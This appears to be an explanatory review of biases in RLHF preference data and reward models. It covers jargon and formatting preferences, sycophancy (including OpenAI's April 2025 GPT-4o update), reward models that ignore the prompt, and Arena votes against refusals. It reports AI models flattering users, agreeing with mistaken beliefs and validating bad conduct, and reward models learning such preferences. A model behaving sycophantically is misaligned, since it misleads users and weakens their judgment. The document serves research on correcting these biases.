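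The editing instructions raise other doubts. GPT-4o was told to add jargon for a "technically proficient audience", but the raters were members of the public with no particular expertise in the subject. They may have disliked the jargon partly because the answers were meant for someone else. The paper's appendix also gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions in the structure pairs could have been structured.

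Adding a fixed phrase to an answer is easier to control than rewriting it. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with this phrase. Nothing else in the answer changed, and the researchers needed no raters to determine which answer was right. But adding a fixed phrase can't make an answer vague or full of jargon.

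### One rule for every question

Raters preferred the jargon version for about 21 of the 100 questions. After the extra training, the reward models preferred it at almost the same rate, 21.7%. If people and models had picked jargon independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on 33.5% of pairs, and the reported figures imply that they disagreed on at least 33%. The models seem to have learned to choose jargon less often, but not to recognise when people want it. Because the majorities were so narrow, some of the remaining disagreement is noise.

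Miscalibration is a poor measure here because a model can score well on it by following a blanket rule. A reward model that always rejected jargon would disagree with people on only 20.9% of the pairs, a lower rate than that of the retrained models. But it would be wrong on every question for which people preferred the technical answer.

Averages can also hide what happens on individual prompts, as with the two-headed model's length correlation. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. On general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones on general instructions, and all five favoured longer ones on school mathematics problems. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both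 act on comparisons within a prompt, so an average near zero does little to keep length bias out of their results.

The researchers could have taken the question into account when they built the edited training pairs, because GPT-4o had also labelled whether each question was technical and whether it called for a list. However, they selected pairs only by whether the responses had the feature, and they always marked the edited response as rejected. For vagueness, they tested only research questions, for which they regarded a preference for vague answers as a clear flaw. But someone new to a subject might reasonably prefer a broad overview to a detailed account of one aspect.

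A developer could instead ask people to judge each edited pair and use the majority's choice as the label. This would preserve cases where jargon or a list helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment, so three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $3,000 per feature. The raters would need to resemble the people asking the questions, or answers written for specialists would keep losing.

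## Agreement with the user: a preference people have but may not endorse

The raters who rejected most of the jargon in edited answers split about evenly over flattery. Many people like to hear that they are right, but some might not stand by that preference if they thought about it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways.

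Agreement is unwanted only in some cases, because users are often right and a model should tell them so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsement of a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or qualification. Such agreement can concern a fact, such as who wrote a poem, or the user's own conduct in a quarrel.

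### What annotators reward

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. It predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

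No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a 56% win rate would turn an even split between agreeing and disagreeing answers into 92% agreement.

Real training gave mixed results. Answers chosen by best-of-N selection with the reward model for Claude 2 gave in to users' wrong guesses and repeated their mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback to their opinions. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

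Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts at each. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. The correction gave no explanation, so the agreeing answer may have scored higher partly because it was more detailed. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

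Crowd workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The mistaken belief was someone else's, so answers that agreed with it didn't flatter the workers. Those who preferred such answers were more likely persuaded by a good argument for something false.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three data sets. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more with the claim than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

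| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of pairs in the first two data sets and 52% in the third. Part of this preference is justified, because when a user's factual claim is correct, the response that agrees with it is usually more accurate. A developer who balanced agreement across all prompts would weaken the reward for agreeing with users who are right.

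The last row is closer to sycophancy, and the data sets differ on it. Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the response that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers check and reweight each kind of claim separately, but they didn't train a model on reweighted data.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. That can't fully explain the difference between Arena and Community Alignment, since people wrote their own prompts for both. The two datasets differed in their instructions, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses.

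### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback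 sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company withdrew the whole update, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI also considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

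### From a preference for agreement to a reward for it

A reward model may not favour agreement on average, even if annotators choose it more often than correction. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimization the result depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing response being preferred, across pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of these pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where its error is glaring. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correcting response's.

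To measure the preference in public reward models, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken guess or a challenge from the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

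The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, which stops training from making sycophancy more common, subtracts a penalty from agreeing responses, but only when the user's belief is false. In terms of the drift penalty $\beta$, the smallest sufficient penalty for prompt $x$ is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. If every agreeing response scored exactly 0.5 above every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.5. If the reward already favoured correction, the penalty would be zero.

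Shapira and colleagues don't train a model with the penalty, and it wouldn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for a quarrel between flatmates.

### What agreement does to the people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how such affirmation affects people.

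In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares the average ratings of participants who received support with those who received criticism.

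| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat participants' actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever they had done, so the experiment does not compare flattery with honesty. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to give the chatbot a low rating. The first experiment is better evidence of a preference for unwarranted agreement, because the forum had judged the writer to be at fault.

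### Choices in the moment and judgments on reflection

One view is that this preference is real and developers should respect it. People choose friends partly for their sympathy, and a developer has no special knowledge of who was right in someone else's quarrel. If the developer relabels comparisons in which people preferred the supportive answer, it puts its own judgment of what helps users in place of theirs.

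The opposing view is that people want accuracy and prefer flattery by mistake. Participants who talked to the supportive chatbot called their chatbot objective and fair about as often as participants who talked to the critical one did. They may have valued its support because they thought it was impartial. A chatbot instructed to take their side can't be impartial, so their high ratings may rest on a mistake.

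The disagreement is about whether a person's momentary judgment or their reflective judgment should count when the two differ. Preference labels and thumbs ratings record the momentary judgment, made soon after reading an answer. The reflective judgment is what the same person would say after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them.

An experiment could test whether people endorse their preference for a supportive chatbot by telling participants how it had been instructed and asking them to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues explained the instructions only after collecting the ratings. If the supportive chatbot's ratings fell sharply after the explanation, people had probably wanted an honest opinion. If people still preferred it, knowing that it would have supported them whatever they had done, removing the preference would override something they want. Cheng and colleagues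 suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in an insincere confidant.

Researchers could also ask people which kind of adviser they want before a conversation starts, and again a month later, when they know how the conflict turned out. They could also show people the same pair of answers on different days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in a rater's state as a separate source of bias in labels, and a preference that appears only in some states is a weak basis for training. Reflective answers can mislead too, because people may say they want honesty when they would never choose a candid adviser. Letting them pick the chatbot for their next conversation would help check this.

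For factual claims, the existing evidence favours the second view. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study chose responses that agreed with a misconception more often when the misconception was harder to spot, which suggests that they were trying to pick the true answer. If they had simply liked agreement, they should have chosen it about as often for obvious misconceptions as for subtle ones. There is no comparable evidence for personal conflicts, where the right answer is often unclear.

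Even a preference that people endorse on reflection may not settle what a model should do, because satisfying it can affect others. Participants who received support were less willing to apologise or make amends to the people they had quarrelled with. Satisfying a preference for lists does not affect others in this way.

Personalisation, which could help with formatting, may make this problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a short profile of the user placed before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

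### When warmth is what the user needs

Someone who describes a bereavement usually needs acknowledgement more than analysis, and someone who is right needs confirmation. People who are wrong may also benefit from a warm answer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studies "conversational receptiveness", which means showing that you understand another person's view while remaining free to disagree.

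They used posts from the same Reddit forum and had language models rewrite replies to be more receptive while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong. In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants compared the original replies with the rewritten ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on average, but those of AI replies only 0.13 points higher. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive replies, and the overall pattern held among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. However, participants were judging replies to other people, so they had less reason than the posters to resent the criticism.

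Common measures of social sycophancy penalise this kind of reply because they count signs such as validation, indirectness and a positive tone. Among replies that all told the writer they were in the wrong, the sycophancy score correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. A developer who used such a score as the agreement detector in Shapira and colleagues' correction would teach the model to correct people more coldly.

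Rewarding warmth carelessly has the opposite risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for them. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views, and the rubric for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

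The researchers trained a small Llama model with each rubric and with a paired rubric that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The difference is modest, but it grew during training and went in the same direction for all 20 values. Isley and colleagues found that asking models to be more receptive could make them more deferential, but models stayed independent when they were first anchored to their own judgment of the case.

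### Removing a planted phrase

Some researchers have tried to make reward models ignore agreement. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train what they call a causal reward model by adding a penalty to the training loss when responses with a feature, such as agreement, receive a different distribution of scores from responses without it. One version of the penalty compares all responses. The other compares preferred responses only with each other, and rejected responses only with each other, so it doesn't discourage the model from scoring preferred responses above rejected ones.

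To test the method, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected response 20% of the time. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. That share fell to 62.64% with the first version of the penalty and 19.78% with the second.

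Requiring the phrase in all 50 answers makes small changes look large. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, a fall in its frequency from 99.8% to 96.8% would produce the better result. The true fall may be much larger, because prompts probably differ, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell.

Ng and colleagues ran a similar test of CARD, their method for keeping only the factors that are independent of a named attribute. They planted the same phrase in the training data and varied how often it accompanied correct answers in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy across these tests was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the causal reward model, 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.49 for random scores.

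The researchers decided where to put the planted phrases, so they knew a model could ignore them without losing anything useful. Natural agreement has no fixed wording and often accompanies correct answers, because users are often right. CARD could therefore discard evidence of correctness along with agreement, just as it could discard detail along with length. Success with a planted phrase doesn't show that a method can separate natural agreement from quality.

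The phrase "Yes, you are right." wasn't always sycophantic in these experiments. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, it was true because the user always suggested the correct answer. In Ng and colleagues' training data, it was true when it opened a preferred response and false when it opened a rejected one. A well-informed judge would reward the phrase when it was true and penalise it when it was false, but both methods are designed to keep it from affecting the score.

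### Constraining the sign of the weight

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead test whether a response depends on the user's opinion. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 grading criteria, and used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

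$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the response's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. To score sycophancy, a grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the model would have praised a poem anyway, its praise doesn't count as sycophantic.

The researchers estimated the weights from rankings that three AI models made using the constitution. Sycophancy received a positive weight for Gemma 3, although the constitution discourages it. Its weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference undetected, but here the developers could see the weight and change it.

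The researchers penalised sycophancy more heavily, selected the highest-scoring responses and trained each model on them. Each model then rated the same texts after users said they liked them and after users said they disliked them. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models but didn't disappear. It also shrank for arguments, even though the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

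Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours couldn't receive negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't receive positive weights. The rankings still determined how much each criterion mattered, and the results were similar. Constraining the signs is a form of stipulation, but unlike deletion, it keeps every comparison available for estimating the other weights.

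If the data favour sycophancy, as Gemma's rankings did, the constraint will usually set its weight to zero. The reward then no longer favours sycophancy directly, but it doesn't include a penalty either, so a developer who wants one still has to choose its size. Some of the preference could also move to a related criterion, such as one against harsh feedback. Gaebler and colleagues warn that it could also be expressed through behaviours missing from the rubric. They didn't test the method under reinforcement learning, where a policy has more opportunity to find such behaviours.

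Comparing a model's answers to prompts with and without the user's opinion can also miss flattery. A model that praises every poem would show no gap, because its praise doesn't depend on what the user thinks. In a personal conflict, deleting "I think I was right" leaves a one-sided account that may still lead the model to take the user's side. The test can also count a reasonable change of mind as sycophancy. If an owner thinks their dog growls out of fear rather than aggression, a good adviser should give that opinion some weight.

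## Preferences learned without regard to the prompt

A reward model can tell flattery from fair agreement only by taking account of what the user said. The right length for a response also depends on the prompt, as do many other features. "Prompt-specific bias" could refer to either of two things. A pattern may hold for some prompts and not others, which is often a sound preference about those prompts, and deleting it can destroy information about them. Or a reward model may largely ignore the prompt when it scores responses, and so apply a preference from one kind of prompt to all the rest. Deleting the pattern from the data doesn't make such a model take account of the prompt.

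### Sustainability in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability more than the competing response lowers a response's win rate in Community Alignment by 34%, to about 33%. The feature appears in 13% of pairs.

Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are indifferent to the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning. The examples suggested a simpler reason for the apparent indifference, that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The request for answers with diverse values probably contributed by encouraging the model to raise values the user hadn't mentioned.

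The political figure is weak evidence, since people in the centre and on the left differ about the environment. Movva and colleagues also don't give a separate win rate for prompts where sustainability matters. But their explanation fits the 36% higher win rate for direct, on-topic answers in the same data.

Suppose that each of 1,000 pairs has one response that stresses sustainability and one that doesn't, and that the topic is relevant to only 40 of the prompts. The split below is invented, except for the overall win rate of 33%.

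| Win rate of the sustainability response | Irrelevant (960 pairs) | Relevant (40 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 31% | 75% | 33% |
| Best fit with one weight for all prompts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After random deletion until the total is even | 48% | 86% | 50% |

A reward model with a single weight for sustainability would score these responses about 0.71 lower on every prompt, including a request for ways to cut a household's emissions. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started out giving the sustainability answer half the time would give it about once in 1,200 times after training.

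Balancing the pairs would prevent this but would also remove most of the evidence that people dislike an unrequested digression. Deleting all the pairs would remove the rest of that evidence, and a policy could then add environmental advice to any answer without losing reward. Movva and colleagues suggest that developers sample responses that protect against such associations. Here, developers could collect more comparisons on prompts where sustainability matters and leave the existing labels unchanged.

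Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the relevant context. Flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in Anthropic's data. If a developer mixes these data sets, a reward model can't adjust its scores to the audience unless the wording of the prompt indicates which audience it is.

### How far reward models ignore the prompt

Ordinary training does little to stop a reward model from ignoring the prompt. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss by learning what preferred responses have in common. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested an open reward model on two of its own training sets. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others chosen at random. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred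 around their original values.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons and then removed text from the start of each conversation before scoring the replies. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.5% when they removed 90% of the context, and to 61.8% when they removed 97%. The small drop at 90% is limited evidence that the model ignores the prompt, because the information needed to judge a reply tends to come near the end of a conversation, and the last tenth may well include the user's latest question.

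Dou and colleagues also edited a few conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted, but the reply still scored fairly high. They trained a reward model to give more weight to relevant parts of the context. In helpfulness comparisons, the policy trained with it won 38% and lost 22% against one trained with an ordinary reward model.

Reward models' scores do depend on whether a response fits its prompt. In *Poolwise* (2026), the models scored a response higher under its original prompt than under three related ones 94% to 97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, five models fell to chance, so the original prompts alone didn't explain their higher scores.

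This is compatible with what Mao and colleagues found. Suppose a model scores two answers about exercise 3 and 2 under their own prompt, and −4 and −5 under a question about tax. Both scores drop because the answers are now off topic, but the gap between them is still 1. Preference training depends on such gaps, as does choosing between candidate answers to one prompt.

The right gap under a random prompt is also unclear, since neither answer about exercise helps someone asking about tax. A more informative test would keep the topic and change what the user wants, for example from a brief answer to a detailed one. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) provides some evidence on ordinary pairs, finding that reward models rely too heavily on simple cues, such as length and compliance, when they score pairs they haven't seen before.

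### Splitting the reward in two

Mao and colleagues divide a reward model's score into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

They call $r_1$ the prompt-related reward and $r_2$ the prompt-free reward. Because labels depend only on differences between scores, it is enough to split the gap $\Delta r$ between two responses. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

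$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The average is over prompts, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced these two responses. After subtracting $\Delta r_2$, the remaining gap favours neither response on average. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

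For example, suppose one response recommends an eco-friendly hotel and the other a cheap one, and only two prompts, equally likely, could have produced the pair. The reward model scores the eco-friendly hotel 2 points lower than the cheap one when the user wants the cheapest option and 1 point lower when the user wants the greenest. The prompt-free gap is the average, −1.5, which leaves a prompt-related part of −0.5 for the first user and +0.5 for the second. The prompt-related part has the correct sign for both users, but the prompt-free gap outweighs it for the second, so the model still scores the cheap hotel higher.

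A plain average of the scores would be less reliable because one extreme value can dominate it. Suppose a response scores a million points higher than its rival on one prompt in 1,000 and 1 point lower on the others. The plain average puts it about 1,000 points ahead, while the equation gives a prompt-free gap of about −1.

During training, the researchers calculate the prompt-free gap between the winner and the loser in each pair. They sort the pairs into two groups by this gap and update the model only on the group with smaller or negative gaps. The other pairs go back into the pool and may be used later. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model's general preferences don't already explain, including those where they favour the loser.

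In a data set where the longer response won 80% of pairs, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. On a standard collection of 300,000 pairs, accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for *RRM* (2024), which adds training pairs built from responses to other prompts. The gains carried over to the answers users would see. When reward models trained on Reddit comparisons were used to pick the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.7%, compared with 35.8% for ordinary training and 41.1% for RRM.

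In another experiment, Mao and colleagues made the preferred response depend on an instruction. They copied half of their Reddit pairs and swapped the winner and loser in each copy. If the original winner was longer, they added to the copy's prompt a request for the shortest possible response; otherwise, they added a request for the longest. A model that uses the prompt can learn from both versions, but one that ignores it receives contradictory labels.

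Ordinary training on the combined data scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The new method scored 51.6%, recovering nearly all of the loss. However, Mao and colleagues say it prioritized the original pairs, which were harder to learn. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model followed the length instructions, although the researchers' plots suggest the model learned prompt-related preferences from both kinds of pair.

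### Rewarding dependence on the prompt

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, trace the problem to parts of the training data in which a response's quality depends only weakly on the context. These examples encourage a reward model to ignore the context everywhere. Instead of deleting them, the researchers add a term to the training objective that rewards the model when its scores depend on the prompt. The term is the conditional mutual information between the prompt $X$ and the predicted reward $R$, given the response $Y$:

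$$I(X; R \mid Y) = H(R \mid Y) - H(R \mid X, Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the score of a known response. If a response could belong to either of two equally likely prompts and scores the same under both, the value is 0. If the two scores differ, knowing the prompt determines the score, and the value is 1 bit. Exact values are usually hard to calculate, but *InfoPO* (2025) describes a lower bound that researchers can maximise by contrasting real prompt-response pairs with mismatched ones.

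Liu and colleagues report that their method scores responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on other data, and produces better aligned policies. But mutual information measures only how much the prompt matters, not whether it matters in the right way. The scores for the two exercise answers depend heavily on the prompt, even though the gap between them never changes. If a model rewarded agreement with whatever the user believed, its scores would also depend on the prompt. The model still has to learn from the preference labels which response suits which prompt.

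### Recovering the prompt from the answer

An answer that addresses a question usually reveals what the question was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use this to measure how well a response fits its prompt. They train a decoder $D$ that takes a numerical representation of a response and predicts the representation $x$ of the prompt. The error is the response's alignment score, so a lower score means a better fit:

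$$s(x,y) = \lVert D(y) - x \rVert^2$$

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use the subject and ignore the style. In a test on 300 responses, it scored the original above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time. It scored responses people had preferred above those they had rejected 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information the labels don't contain. It also means the decoder can't predict which of two relevant answers people will prefer.

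The reward model then trains with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. If the winner fits the prompt better, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, and the model has to widen the reward gap to reach the same loss. If the loser fits better, the correction already lowers the loss, so the model learns less from the pair.

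In the larger of two models, $k$ was 64,000. At that strength, if the rejected response fits the prompt better by only 0.001, the correction adds 64 to the gap and the pair has almost no effect on training. The researchers turned the correction off for the roughly 7% of pairs in which this difference exceeded 0.005, so differences of 0.001 are probably common. If so, the method nearly deletes many pairs in which people chose the response that fit the prompt less well.

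The table shows the larger model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All pairs | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

With the smaller model, RRM had higher overall accuracy, at 75.5% against 74.5%. The decoder also had a modest effect on selected answers, raising the length-controlled win rate in best-of-8 selection from 48.3% to 49.9%. The larger reward model scored an on-topic answer above a version that drifted off topic in 64.2% of pairs, up from 50.0%, but it still scored the drifting version higher in more than a third.

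Lu and colleagues suggest that the safety scores are lower because refusals often contain little about the request, so they can look off topic even when refusing is right. They also warn that the decoder may favour answers that are relevant but false. For example, "Ethanol boils at 100°C" reveals the question as clearly as the correct temperature does.

### Preferences that should hold for every prompt

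All three methods treat dependence on the prompt as a good sign, and Mao and colleagues say that ideally preferences would depend only on prompt-related information. But preferences for correct spelling and honesty are worth learning even though they apply to almost every prompt, with exceptions such as a request for dialogue for a character who can't spell. Some preferences that do depend on the prompt also aren't worth learning.

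| | Worth learning | Not worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the prompt | Sustainability advice for someone who asks for it | Agreement with the user's mistaken belief |
| Same for almost every prompt | Correct spelling, honesty | Padding |

In Mao and colleagues' equation, a general preference for correct spelling is part of the prompt-free reward. Once the model had learned this preference strongly, their procedure would postpone many pairs in which the better-spelled response won and keep training on those in which it lost. The preference probably wouldn't disappear, because the procedure postpones a pair only when its prompt-free gap is relatively large, and can use that pair again later. The higher RewardBench scores also suggest that any such harm is small on average, but Mao and colleagues didn't test spelling or honesty separately.

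Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt in their text embeddings didn't help predict which response people preferred. They suggest this is because responses often imply the prompt's important details. For example, a response that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals the destination and the budget.

If this is right, a reward model can score responses well without the prompt by inferring what the user asked rather than by relying on a crude habit. This also complicates the split between prompt-free and prompt-related reward. Suppose one response gives the correct boiling point of ethanol and the other gives a wrong one. Almost every prompt that could have produced both responses is a question about ethanol's boiling point, so the correct response should be preferred under all of them. The equation would then assign almost all of the reward gap between the two responses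 to the prompt-free reward, even though the preference is for a correct answer to the user's question.

The embedding result has other possible explanations. Movva and colleagues' method subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, so anything the prompt contributes equally to both would cancel out. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers. General-purpose embeddings may miss small details in a prompt that change what the user needs.

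The prompt could also matter too rarely to show up in an average. In the invented sustainability example, always predicting that the sustainability response will lose is right for 670 of the 1,000 pairs. Taking the prompt into account raises the number of correct predictions only to 690, but it reverses the prediction for all 40 prompts where sustainability matters.

Researchers could test whether a reward model takes the prompt into account by showing people the same two responses under different prompts. A good reward model would give the higher score to whichever response people preferred under each prompt. A model that always scored the honest answer higher would pass if people preferred that answer under every prompt.

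## Votes against refusals: when developers overrule annotators

Whether a model should refuse depends on the prompt, but LMArena voters tend to reject refusals of every kind. Of all the features Movva and colleagues found in the site's votes, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering a response's win rate by 31%, to about 35%.

Some of these refusals deserved to lose because the requests were harmless. But in the pairs where the feature is strongest, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often supplies the unsafe content. Voters almost always chose the unsafe response. They also tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this pattern remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

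The paper's examples are mostly requests for sexual or disturbing fiction, and many developers would want a model to refuse the most explicit ones. Another prompt asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. This is closer to ordinary horror, so calling the refusal correct is a judgment about policy.

People's dislike of refusals also shows in whether they continue a conversation. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after the same model answered a nearly identical one in another conversation. Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough risky prompts for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Some users who left may have accepted the refusal and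 had nothing more to ask.

### Relabelling 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing is right 25% of the time. The model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

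The model trained on the relabelled data still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues don't report how often it preferred a refusal to a good answer when the request was harmless, which is the most likely side effect of relabelling. They also didn't use the model to train a policy.

The researchers also recalculated the ratings of 30 chatbots using the swapped votes. Sixteen moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means a 57% chance of winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most, which suggests they refuse less often. Each model's rating was probably based on only a few thousand votes, since 1,000 votes caused such large shifts. The same 1,000 would have less effect on a larger leaderboard.

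### How relabelling differs from deletion

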